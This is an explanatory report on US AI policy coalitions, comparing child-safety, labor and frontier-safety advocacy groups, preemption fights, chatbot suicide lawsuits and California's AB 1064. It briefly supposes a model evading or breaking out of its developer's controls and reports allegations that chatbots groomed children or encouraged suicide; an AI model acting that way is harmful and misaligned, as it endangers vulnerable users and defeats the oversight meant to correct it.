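# Campaigners on present AI harms as allies of catastrophic-risk advocates

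## Who are the two camps and what do they want?

Two kinds of organization campaign in the United States for binding rules on artificial intelligence. Present-harm groups work on harm that AI is causing now, or will soon cause, to children who confide in chatbots, actors whose voices software can copy, and employees whose shifts and discipline are decided by an algorithm. Frontier-safety groups work mainly on disasters that more capable systems could cause, from biological weapons to the loss of human control over AI. Both lobby the same legislatures, sometimes over the same bill, and a handful of organizations work on both kinds of harm.

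### Frontier AI, catastrophe and companion chatbots

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The boundary changes over time. PauseAI (2024), a grassroots movement, published a plan to halt the training of AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Four months later, PauseAI (2025) had reworded the headline demand to cover "the most powerful general AI systems", without naming a model. Laws need a more precise definition. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, applies above a set threshold of computing power, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue of $500 million or more, according to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation.

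Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) lists cyberattacks, bioweapon misuse and loss of human control as the main worries. SB 53, in MultiState's summary, sets the threshold at an incident that injures at least 50 people or does $1 billion in damage. A bad train crash could injure that many people, so the legal threshold is far below human extinction. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that concerns human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

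Campaigners do not always keep to these meanings. When the AFL-CIO, the largest American labor federation, launched its AI program, the California union leader Lorena Gonzalez called unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". The federation's accompanying principles cover jobs, surveillance, copyright and civil rights, but not extinction or loss of control.

Frontier-safety groups want binding rules on how companies develop, test, secure and report on frontier AI, aimed mainly at catastrophic risk. The American versions so far are fairly mild. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared bills in California, New York and Michigan and found that all three would make major developers publish their safety and security protocols. It also found that state legislators had moved away from liability and toward transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047,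 an earlier California bill. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly reports that the most demanding bills failed and that the ones that passed resemble what the industry already does.

A companion chatbot is an AI system designed or used for ongoing emotional, social or romantic conversation. Children and Screens, a nonprofit that studies digital media and child development, contrasts such platforms with software that performs a single task. Character.AI, Replika and Nomi are companion products by design, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT becomes one when a lonely teenager treats it as a friend, so both sets of campaigners can challenge a frontier company over the same product. In Common Sense Media's national survey, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, 72% of American teenagers had tried a companion and over half used one at least a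 few times a month. About a third of the users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did.

### States, Congress and preemption

The US Constitution leaves states wide power to protect people within their borders, but valid federal law prevails where the two conflict. States have done most of the legislating on AI. By the AFL-CIO's count, all 50 have introduced rules on AI and around 40 have passed some. In May 2025, James Steyer, who heads the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media, counted only one federal AI safety law. California, New York and Illinois have led on frontier AI. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls this "reverse federalism", in which states settle on a common approach and the federal government then builds a national standard on it. A national standard would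 suit OpenAI, which otherwise answers to many legislatures.

Preemption is a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. Its supporters want to spare companies from having to follow different requirements in different states. Its scope depends on the drafting. A 2025 proposal from House Republicans would have barred states from enforcing any AI laws for ten years. Common Sense Media (2025) and its allies objected that this would block bills on sexualized companions, recommendation algorithms and whistleblowers. Other proposals include a carve-out, which leaves a subject such as child safety to the states.

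Preemption can also block state rules on frontier AI while leaving most other subjects alone. Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. An earlier draft would have preempted state rules on the deployment and use of AI for three years. Critics called that too broad, and the sponsors narrowed the bill. As introduced, it would bar states from regulating catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting.

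Many campaigners say they want a federal "floor" and no "ceiling". If Congress required companies to report a serious incident within 15 days, for example, a state could still demand a report within three days under a floor, but not under a ceiling. The phrase appears in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), a letter from unions and their allies, who also condemned President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws.

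### What each group asks for

Child-safety groups argue largely from tests of actual products. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) reported on assessments of several companion apps, made with a Stanford psychiatry lab, and concluded that nobody under 18 should use them. Researchers from ParentsTogether Action, a parents' advocacy group, spent 50 hours talking to 50 Character.AI bots through accounts registered to children. They logged 669 harmful responses and classed 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation. Because adults ran the conversations, the figure shows how the bots respond to an account marked as a child's, not how often real children get such responses. Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children, distrusts voluntary fixes. In its *Statement on Character.AI’s Pledge to Prevent Kids from Using Its Chatbots* (2025), its director, Josh Golin, welcomed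 the pledge but said companies had usually broken such promises. The federal bill closest to these groups' aims is the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots disclose that they are not human, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office (*Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025).

SAG-AFTRA, the union of film, television and radio performers, is concerned about a gap in property rights. It points out that Americans have no general federal right to control the use of their own image, and that state protections vary. Its members could have to compete for work against digital copies of themselves. The AFL-CIO, which represents 63 unions with nearly 15 million workers, has a much wider agenda. Its *Introduction* to AI in the workplace lists eight principles, from collective bargaining over new technology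 to rules for what government agencies buy.

On the frontier side, the Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) has the broadest scope, covering political chaos, extreme concentration of power, weapons and loss of control. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund frames the danger as one of national security, and its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* begins with American chipmaking. Secure AI Project works on legislation and co-sponsored SB 53, which in California means that it promoted the bill from outside the legislature. In a release from Encode, its co-founder Thomas Woodside praised the bill for making developers' safety practices visible. The group's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, has since asked for more, in an endorsement that Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California published.

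| Group | Camp | Harm it starts from | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Present harm | Emotional and sexual harm to minors from AI companions | No companions for under-18s; yearly child-safety risk assessments, with investigations and fines by the state attorney general |
| ParentsTogether Action | Present harm | Grooming, manipulation and encouragement of self-harm in chats with children | Government safety rules like those for other children's products |
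| Fairplay | Present harm | Chatbots that draw in children, and company promises that do not last | A legal duty on all AI companies to keep children off such chatbots |
| SAG-AFTRA | Present harm | Digital replicas that take performers' work | A law requiring consent and pay for use of a person's digital voice or likeness |
| AFL-CIO | Present harm | Surveillance, automated discipline and job loss | Bargaining over new technology; human review and a right of appeal |
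| Future of Life Institute | Frontier safety | Mass-casualty attacks, concentrated power, loss of control | A pause on frontier experiments; no superintelligence for at least 15 years; licensing, audits and liability |
| CAIS Action Fund | Frontier safety | Malicious use of AI and threats to national security | Chip export controls and a chip registry; safeguards; whistleblower protection |
| Secure AI Project | Frontier safety | Attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons | Mandatory safety tests before release and minimum safety standards |
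| PauseAI | Frontier safety | AI that nobody knows how to build safely | A treaty, and an international agency that must approve large training runs |

The two camps' demands differ most in which stage of an AI product's life they would regulate. Present-harm groups mainly want rules on how products are used: who may use them, what they may say, whose voices they may copy, and whether an employer may fire someone based on their output. Frontier-safety groups want rules that apply earlier, while a company trains and tests a model, because some of the dangers they fear could arise before anything goes on sale. A ban on AI companions for minors would therefore not restrict the training of the next model, and PauseAI's treaty would not help a child already talking to an existing chatbot.

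The two camps' demands partly overlap. The AFL-CIO also asks for testing before and during use, whistleblower protection and legal liability, and frontier-safety lists include similar demands for all three. PauseAI wants to ban training on copyrighted material, a cause important to artists, and one of its stated reasons is that the ban would slow progress toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

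Members of each camp disagree among themselves. CAIS Action Fund wants federal money for American chip manufacturing, while PauseAI suggests that governments consider limiting advances in computer hardware. Among the unions, SAG-AFTRA strongly supported the Trump administration's call for a federal law against abusive digital replicas, as Fox News reported in March 2026, but the AFL-CIO helped lead the workers' letter that attacked the same policy framework for stripping states of power.

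### Organizations that belong to both camps

Encode, which some documents call Encode Justice or Encode AI, began as a youth organization; its founder, Sneha Revanur, was 15. Its *Our values and priorities* lists both preventing AI-enabled catastrophe and keeping children and families safe online. Encode has also backed bills on both issues. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded it as a sponsor of SB 53, and Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* lists it as a supporter of that bill, which concerns children's companion chatbots. Zershaaneh Qureshi, presenting an interview with Revanur, describes a coalition of family-first conservatives, grieving mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers.

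Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which the former congressman Brad Carson and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded in late 2023, combines both camps' concerns in its program. *Our Priorities* lists current harms and emerging risks under separate headings. Under current harms, ARI asks for better data on jobs and an opt-out for creators who do not want AI trained on their work. Under emerging risks, it asks for tests of whether advanced systems can help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. ARI opposes preemption "until and unless" strong federal guardrails exist, so it might accept preemption in exchange for those guardrails, which a group committed to state power would refuse. Route Fifty reported that ARI opened a state-level operation in September 2026 to work on frontier risks and on threats to workers and families.

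The Alliance for Secure AI came to this position after starting with concerns about frontier AI. International Business Times' *Shifting the Narrative* introduced it in 2025 as a nonprofit that educates the public, policymakers and journalists about advanced AI. In an early open letter on ThePetitionSite, *Demand Transparency and Accountability in AI Now*, the Alliance asked for a federal body with the power to hold frontier companies to safety and security standards, then immediately raised jobs. Wikipedia's article *Alliance for Secure AI* records that it has criticized Meta and OpenAI over harms to children and, in March 2026, launched a website that counts job losses employers have linked to AI. This is weaker evidence of belonging to both camps than Encode's, because criticism and a website require less of an organization than carrying a bill.

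Two letters from 2026 roughly show who is in each camp. The AFL-CIO, several large unions and the Writers Guild of America West signed the workers' letter. A September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called for mandatory government standards and independent audits for advanced AI, and described the risks as catastrophic and "plausibly existential". Common Sense Media and the main frontier-safety lobbies signed it, but no union or artists' group did. Encode, ARI and the Future of Life Institute signed both letters.

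### Four tests of political capacity

Turning a signed letter into law takes political capacity, which is the ability to get binding rules adopted and kept through votes, access, public attention, money and organization. A parents' campaign may have a lot of this capacity but add none to the push for frontier oversight if everything it wins concerns children's chatbots. Four questions help determine whether such a campaign adds any, and the same campaign can pass some and fail others.

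1. Does it raise attention to frontier risk? Coverage, hearings and polls count here when they concern catastrophic risk. Alarm about AI in general, or about chatbots and teenagers, counts only so far as some of it carries over.

2. Does it bring allies who act on frontier risk? Acting means spending something scarce, such as a lobbyist's time, a member's phone call or a favor from a legislator. A name on a joint letter is a start, though a cheap one.

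3. Does it put frontier clauses into law? The wording matters more than the title of the act. SB 53 became law, but only after changes that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed in its analysis: among other things, legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

4. Does it keep them there? A later legislature can repeal a clause, and Congress can preempt it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, which make up most of what a state frontier law contains. Under that version a state could have kept its law on children's chatbots and lost much of its law on frontier AI.

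## Why might campaigns on present harms help frontier oversight, or hurt it?

Parents who campaign against companion chatbots are not asking for audits of frontier models. Their campaign can help bring about such audits only if they persuade legislators to act, the legislators write a bill that covers more than children's products, and someone defends the broader provisions when the bargaining gets hard. People who favor an alliance and people who oppose one mostly agree that parents can persuade legislators. They disagree about the other two steps, and because those disagreements are largely factual, the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 can help settle them.

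### Attention, numbers and shared machinery

Salience is the weight voters give an issue compared with other issues. It differs from opinion, because a voter can favor strict AI laws without ever voting on that basis. The risk of extinction from AI has very little salience. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in the AI politics publication Transformer, cites a Seismic Foundation poll in which existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. A rally against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

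Harm to children has far more political appeal. According to Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, 90% of Americans want Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of tech industry growth. Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer at Common Sense Media, told Transformer that concern about children had brought safety into a debate that was otherwise about beating China.

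John Sherman, a former television producer who is now president of the AI Risk Network, wants safety advocates to seek out anyone with a grievance about AI, such as parents or the neighbors of a planned data center. Extinction is his main worry, but he told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". His argument depends on enough people with other grievances later taking up his concern about extinction, and they might not. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a study across several countries, found that political messages about AI's economic effects shifted people's policy views but made them less likely to take political action.

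Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing coalition work at the advocacy group Humans First, makes an argument that requires less of the parents. He thinks persuasion alone will never outweigh the industry's money and influence, so AI safety needs constituencies that can lend it their power. He also argues that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the organized groups that turn up will shape what it passes. On this account, parents only have to turn up for the same bill as catastrophic-risk advocates, whether or not they fear a rogue superintelligence.

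The argument that it would be the same bill depends heavily on McCoy's diagnosis. McCoy calls lost jobs, surveillance and harm to children "symptoms", and says the underlying problem is a small set of investors and executives who answer to nobody. Plenty of people could accept that and then propose a tax on AI companies or a ban on data centers, neither of which would let a government find out whether a new model can help someone make a pathogen.

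Systems built to address present harms could also serve frontier oversight, even if nobody changes their beliefs. Weiss wants companies to test AI products before children use them, the way manufacturers test car seats. The original text of AB 1064, the California children's chatbot bill that his organization promoted, would have required AI developers to put their products through a safety audit. A state with such a system has the legal power to demand tests, people who know how to examine a model, and an office that receives the results. If legislators later want to test whether models help with biological weapons, they can extend that power instead of creating a new one. Similarly, a channel for reports of self-harm could also take reports of a model that evaded its developer's controls.

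Campaigns on present harms are likely to help frontier oversight when they lead to laws that regulate how companies design products, not just particular harms. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, prefers rules on the design process because they can catch risks that nobody has thought of yet. An age limit on companion chatbots regulates only one harm, so it gives other campaigners little they can use.

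Even a good law requiring audits of children's AI products would only partly help frontier oversight. Regulators could reuse the legal power and the office, but they would need different tests. ParentsTogether Action's researchers could find grooming by patiently using child accounts, whereas a biological-weapons test needs specialists. A children's audit would also come too late for dangers that arise before a product goes on sale. AB 1064 is a discouraging precedent, because Governor Newsom vetoed it even though the version that reached him no longer contained the audit system.

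Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer that he worries about a patchwork of laws that each treat one risk in their own way. He would prefer federal rules on the transparency and auditing of frontier companies' safety practices, with risks to children handled inside that larger framework.

### Movements that drift

Anton Leicht, a researcher who writes about AI politics, agrees that present harms have political force but doubts that frontier oversight will benefit much from it. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he argues that few people will join a movement because of complicated arguments about loss of control, so organizers will have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment, inequality and big technology companies. The members, he says, will then judge the movement by its progress toward specific demands.

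That suits a union, whose demands in five years will probably resemble its demands today, but useful frontier policy changes with the technology. A limit on the computing power used in training, for instance, makes most sense while progress comes mainly from bigger training runs. It makes less sense once companies get more out of a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. Leicht thinks that a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level would have been stuck with an unworkable demand by 2025. A small group of experts can change its demands in a week, but members of a mass movement can feel betrayed by such a change.

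He adds that a safety movement has no measure of its progress. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and still keep to their goal, because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. Nobody can observe whether the probability of a catastrophe is falling. Some apparent victories may even make matters worse. For example, if a company stops releasing its most advanced models but keeps using them internally, it is not clear that anyone is safer.

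So the demands become outdated, or they shift toward causes that members already feel strongly about. Leicht expects this shift to be common, since those causes have simpler stories and easier remedies. This shift also lets politicians answer "people want AI regulated" with a law that does nothing about frontier risk, and most of the movement will be satisfied.

PauseAI US has a partial answer. Felix De Simone, its organizing director, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the group welcomes people with all sorts of worries about AI, provided they accept its proposed solutions. Its supporters share a demand but can have different motives. The Leave campaign in Britain's referendum on the European Union, which is Leicht's own example of a successful movement, worked the same way. Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab told Transformer something similar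 about climate campaigners, whose tactics differ wildly but who all want less warming. This seems a decent answer for a movement with one large and lasting demand, but it does little for advocates who need public support for audit rules that they may want to rewrite next year.

Leicht's later essays add a reason to keep some subjects out of public debate. In *Seductive Salience*, he argues that once an issue becomes highly salient, its fate depends on the general political mood. He expects voters to blame AI for unemployment whatever the cause, and politicians to attach AI to whatever they were already campaigning on. He considers this tolerable where almost any law would be an improvement, but thinks frontier rules need precision and can backfire if they are clumsy. He would rather have specialists from industry and the safety side settle those rules away from public attention, though he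 admits to some unease about delaying the public's say.

Leicht's argument depends on companies being willing to compromise in private. He concedes that if they are not, it is rational for advocates of regulation to escalate, and he warns the industry that forcing them to do so will lead to worse laws. McCoy thinks the companies have too much power for quiet argument to move them. If he is right, much of the case for avoiding publicity no longer holds.

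### Who will fight for the clause?

If the alliance holds and a popular bill is moving, frontier-safety groups might try to add a provision to it, such as a clause in a child-safety bill that gives federal evaluators more power over frontier models. Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, which proposes a federal bargain over state laws, thinks they will usually fail. A provision without real political leverage behind it can be cut at any time, especially near the end, when sponsors are seeking the last few votes. A labor group has no good reason to use its influence on frontier risk if a narrower version of the bill already deals with jobs.

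Industry money makes the clause even more vulnerable. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, with $100 million. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leicht doubts that even this much money could defeat a popular child-safety bill, but it could get one clause removed that few voters have heard of.

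Suppose a Senate bill needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster and has 62 with child-safety provisions alone. Adding a strong frontier clause would lose three of those votes, and adding a weaker one would lose two. Five of the other supporters follow the advice of present-harm groups. We can compare the bargaining when those groups do not care about the frontier clause with the bargaining when they would sink any bill that lacks one.

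| Version of the bill | Allies do not insist | Allies with 5 votes insist on a frontier clause |
|---|---|---|
| Child-safety provisions only | 62 votes, passes | 57 votes, fails |
| With the strong clause | 59 votes, fails | 59 votes, fails |
| With the weaker clause | 60 votes, passes | 60 votes, passes |

If the allies do not insist on a frontier clause, the sponsors cut it. They could pass the weaker version, but they would lose both of their spare votes for something no important supporter has asked for. If the allies do insist, the bill can pass only with the weaker clause, so that clause survives. The strong clause fails in both cases because three senators object to it, and the allies' insistence does not change their votes.

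Small changes in these numbers would change the outcome. Allies with only two votes would gain nothing by insisting on a frontier clause, because the bill would still have 60 votes without one. If a super PAC frightened one more senator away from the weaker clause, that version would have only 59 votes, and nothing would pass while the allies held out. They could end the deadlock at once by accepting a bill without a frontier clause, and the child-safety provisions would become law with 62 votes.

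Leverage therefore depends on what the allies will give up. A parents' group that insists on a frontier clause risks losing protections for children over something its members never asked for, so senators will suspect a bluff. The group might still insist if it expected help in return. Frontier-safety groups have money and technical knowledge, and they could return the favor when the same organizations work on the next bill. Leicht accepts that these assets make them useful partners for now, but expects the assets to matter less as the other groups grow. If a child-safety group or a union publicly refused to support a popular bill until the frontier clause was restored, that would be good evidence against him.

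An alliance can block a bill much more easily than it can pass one. Leicht makes this point in *Press Play To Continue* about earlier fights over preemption. Groups with little in common could all oppose the same text because each had something to lose, and they did not have to agree on a replacement. To pass a bill, a coalition's members have to rank their priorities, and nearly all of the other interests have larger lobbies and more voters than catastrophic risk does. Leicht also notes that an alliance of the populist left and right tends to put off the moderates any bill needs to get 60 votes in the Senate.

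Leicht was writing about the bill to halt data-center construction that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. His critics have a point here, because this bill from the anti-corporate left included a clause on existential risk when it was introduced. According to Sanders's own summary, quoted by a reader in a discussion of *contra leicht on ai pauses*, a reply to Leicht's essay, the bill would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws to protect humanity from existential risks and to protect workers and the environment. But sponsors give up little by including such a clause at introduction, and Leicht's prediction is about the later stage, when they need the last votes.

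A narrow child-safety law could also set back frontier oversight, even if nobody ever proposed a frontier clause, because it would use up the public pressure that might have produced a broader law. Leicht's *AI & Child Safety*, which sounds more hopeful than his other work, describes public alarm about teenagers and chatbots as an opening for broader rules on how persuasive AI systems treat their users. He fears that age limits and special modes for children would waste that opening. Teenagers get around such limits, companies can then blame the child or the parents when something goes wrong, and the public believes the problem is solved.

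### Narrow groups, and the cost of extra causes

Leicht favors a collection of narrow organizations over a movement. Each would speak credibly for one constituency on one set of issues, and he suggests labor and artists with copyright claims as constituencies. His model is Encode, which combined its identity as a youth group with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. A narrow group has specific goals, so it should be harder to capture. If it says something foolish, it is also less likely to embarrass the frontier-safety organizations, because the public does not think of it as part of AI safety.

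Embarrassment of this kind does harm. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the right response to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Transformer reported that Sherman said he regretted the words.

Leicht's plan has two weak spots. First, Encode is an odd model for a narrow group, since it also sponsored the frontier law SB 53, which seems to show that one organization can work on both causes. Second, Leicht warns that politicians take public pressure less seriously when they discover that funders with an agenda arranged it. Narrow groups that quietly took frontier-safety money would invite that suspicion, and politicians could then take sincere parents and artists less seriously too. The plan works best if such groups exist for their own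 reasons, but then, as Leicht himself argues, they have no particular reason to fight for frontier clauses.

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* raises a separate worry, about credibility. In its example, an astronomer has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035, but keeps posting about zoning reform between warnings. Her views on zoning may be correct, but people will still wonder how real the asteroid can be if she has attention left for other issues, and they will begin to see it as one more political cause. Each such opinion reduces her credibility and that of everyone else who warns about the asteroid.

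The essay's example is climate change. Fossil-fuel companies worked for decades to present it as a left-wing hobby, and activists helped them by taking up other fashionable causes, until skeptical Republicans saw climate action as part of a political package they disliked. The essay recommends that safety organizations be formally nonpartisan and deliberately seek champions in both parties, and that their public figures stay silent about pet causes.

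Its target is unrelated politics, such as immigration or the Middle East, and it does not count a position as a second cause if work on AI risk requires that position. Harm from chatbots falls somewhere between the two. An advocate who talks about both chatbots and superintelligence is at least talking about the same companies, so the comparison with zoning is weak. The partisan damage would probably depend on the ally. Child safety has prominent Republican backers, including Senator Josh Hawley, while close ties to organized labor might make frontier safety look like a left-wing cause.

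### Why present-harm groups may refuse

Present-harm groups may not want this alliance. Some of their supporters have long believed that talk of extinction distracts from real harms and flatters AI companies by making their products sound immensely powerful. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru made a version of this charge in June 2023, when she described the extinction story as a diversion by the same people who were pouring money into AI companies. A *Nature* editorial that year argued that the story let a small circle of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation.

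Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the charge of distraction into an explicit argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that do not exist yet. The second premise is that these effects, if real, distract from present harms. For each effect, the philosophers asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would be a distraction.

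Most steps in the argument turned out to be weak. Investment in generative AI did rise sharply, to $25.2 billion in a single year, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in AI policy, as they are in most industries' politics, but tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. In 2024, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the charge is largely unsupported, though they allowed that some distraction is possible, because a government worried about biased training data might fund different things from one worried about loss of control.

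One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on frontier risk, so the verdict does not come from a neutral party. Much of the evidence consists of counterexamples from 2023 and 2024, which show that governments can attend to both kinds of harm, but not that attention to one never reduces attention to the other. The claim that extinction talk flatters the companies looks weaker than the claim that it distracts from present harms. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was among those who argued that current problems deserved full attention, and he would have had little reason to draw attention away from extinction if fear of it were good for business.

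The distraction charge and the frontier advocates' fear of losing out to child safety both assume that one cause gains at the other's expense. If public attention can grow to cover both, each side has less to fear from the other's publicity. But votes for a bill are harder to increase than public attention. In the invented Senate bill, the frontier clause endangered the provisions for children, so a parents' group could want it removed without believing that catastrophic risk is a distraction or hype.

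Some critics of AI object on the more basic ground that the technology does not work very well. Leicht observes that people who worry about AI's effects are often drawn to the view that it is a scam, and someone who believes that will see little point in rules against superintelligence. A reader of *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* still urged safety advocates to join the left, because the left notices harms that are already happening. The reply in the thread was that the two sides disagree about the central premise that AI will transform the world.

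Campaigners on present harms might distance themselves from frontier-safety groups out of caution, even where the two agree. Leicht describes a possible future in which child-safety and labor organizations notice that industry lobbyists leave them alone unless frontier-safety groups are involved. They could then stop inviting those groups to planning calls without denouncing anyone or giving up any principle.

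## What do child-safety groups and frontier-safety groups share?

Child-safety groups and frontier-safety groups both want someone outside the company to examine an AI product before the public uses it. Parents came to this demand through lawsuits, after children who had confided in chatbots died. Only some provisions in the bills they have since backed could also serve frontier oversight. In California, legislators cut the most useful provision, independent audits, from one bill and put a weaker version into another a year later.

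### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and that Character.AI had released it to children without proper safeguards.

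In May 2025 Anne Conway, the federal judge in the case, let most of Garcia's claims go forward. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, but Conway declined to accept that so early in the case. She also let Garcia treat the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The ruling did not decide whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide that.

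Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking their help and offered to draft a suicide note. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Politicians often state the allegation as fact. Steve Padilla's office says in the release *A Victory for Children* that Raine died "after coaching by ChatGPT". Two weeks later, Forlini (2026) still wrote in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that ChatGPT had "allegedly" coached him.

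By March 2026, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations, according to a protest letter signed by EPIC (2026), a privacy organization. A Canadian mother sued in June over her daughter's death, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a nonprofit that represents many of these families, announced three more suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

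Conway's approach could matter for frontier AI too. If a chatbot is a product whose design can be defective, a company that ignores warnings about a model might owe damages to anyone the model injures, including the victims of a cyberattack. But hers was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and other courts need not follow it. Lawsuits are also poorly suited to preventing catastrophe, because they begin after someone has suffered harm, and no company could pay for the damage from a large enough disaster.

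The suits have had a quicker effect on legislators. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited suicides after chatbot conversations as one reason for a 2026 bill on children's chatbots. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan invoked the families when Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the chatbot bill she had written. OpenAI had just announced that it would allow erotica for verified adults, and a statement from her office, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), said this proved that Adam Raine's family and others had been right about AI companies.

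### What the bills would require

Newsom signed a milder chatbot bill, SB 243, on the day he vetoed AB 1064. It requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user to take a break every three hours and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Steve Padilla's office says families can sue over violations.

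Senators from both parties introduced the federal GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to verify their users' ages, and create criminal penalties for companies that knowingly offer minors a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct. A parent could reasonably want all of these measures, but a government would not learn from them what a new model can do.

AB 1064 is harder to classify because it changed so much between February and September 2025. The table lists the original version separately from the one that reached the governor.

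| Provision | Where it appears | Could it serve frontier oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before release | Original AB 1064 | Yes, if legislators added catastrophic harms to the list of things to assess |
| Independent audits | Original AB 1064 | Yes, with auditors who have different skills |
| Incident reports | Original AB 1064 | Yes, if "incident" covered more than harm to a child |
| Whistleblower protection | Original AB 1064 | Yes, if it covered more than violations of a children's law |
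| Right of injured users to sue | SB 243; both versions of AB 1064 | Partly, because it works only after the harm |
| Notice that the user is talking to an AI | SB 243; GUARD Act | No |
| Age checks | GUARD Act | No |
| Limits on companions or sexual conversation for minors | SB 243; both versions of AB 1064; GUARD Act | No |

The original AB 1064 contains nearly everything of use to frontier oversight, and it never became law.

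### The original AB 1064

Common Sense Media sponsored the bill. Its April 2025 text, preserved in AGORA's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act April 2025* (2025), would have created a nine-member standards board in the state government. The board was to write rules by 2028 sorting AI systems into four levels: prohibited, high, moderate and low risk.

Suppose a company sells a general assistant that is popular with teenagers and could also help a skilled adult grow a dangerous pathogen. The bill would have covered the assistant because it applied to any AI system "highly likely" to be used by children. The company would have had to enter it in a public registry and submit whatever risk assessment the board required. If the board's criteria made it high-risk, the company would have had to assess it before and after release, and the assessment would have included its technical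 capabilities and the company's internal governance. From July 2028, an independent auditor would have examined it on a schedule based on its risk level and promptly reported any serious violation to the board.

The company would also have had to report an incident within 30 days of learning of it. Employees, including those of contractors, could have reported suspected violations to the attorney general without fear of retaliation. Violations would have cost $25,000 each, and a child who suffered actual harm could have sued for damages.

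A frontier-safety lobbyist could have written most of that list, but the audit would probably have missed the pathogen. The bill covered "adverse impacts", which it defined as significant harm to a child's health, safety, privacy, education or access to services, and it counted only such harm as an incident. An auditor would have had no particular reason to test the assistant's knowledge of virology. If the model had broken out of its developer's test environment, the company would have had nothing to report unless a child was harmed.

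The bill also required the least study of some of the products in its most serious risk category. Only high-risk products needed assessments before and after release. A companion chatbot that could foreseeably manipulate a child was instead classed as a prohibited risk. The audits would still have applied, but the developer's main duty was to keep children from using it.

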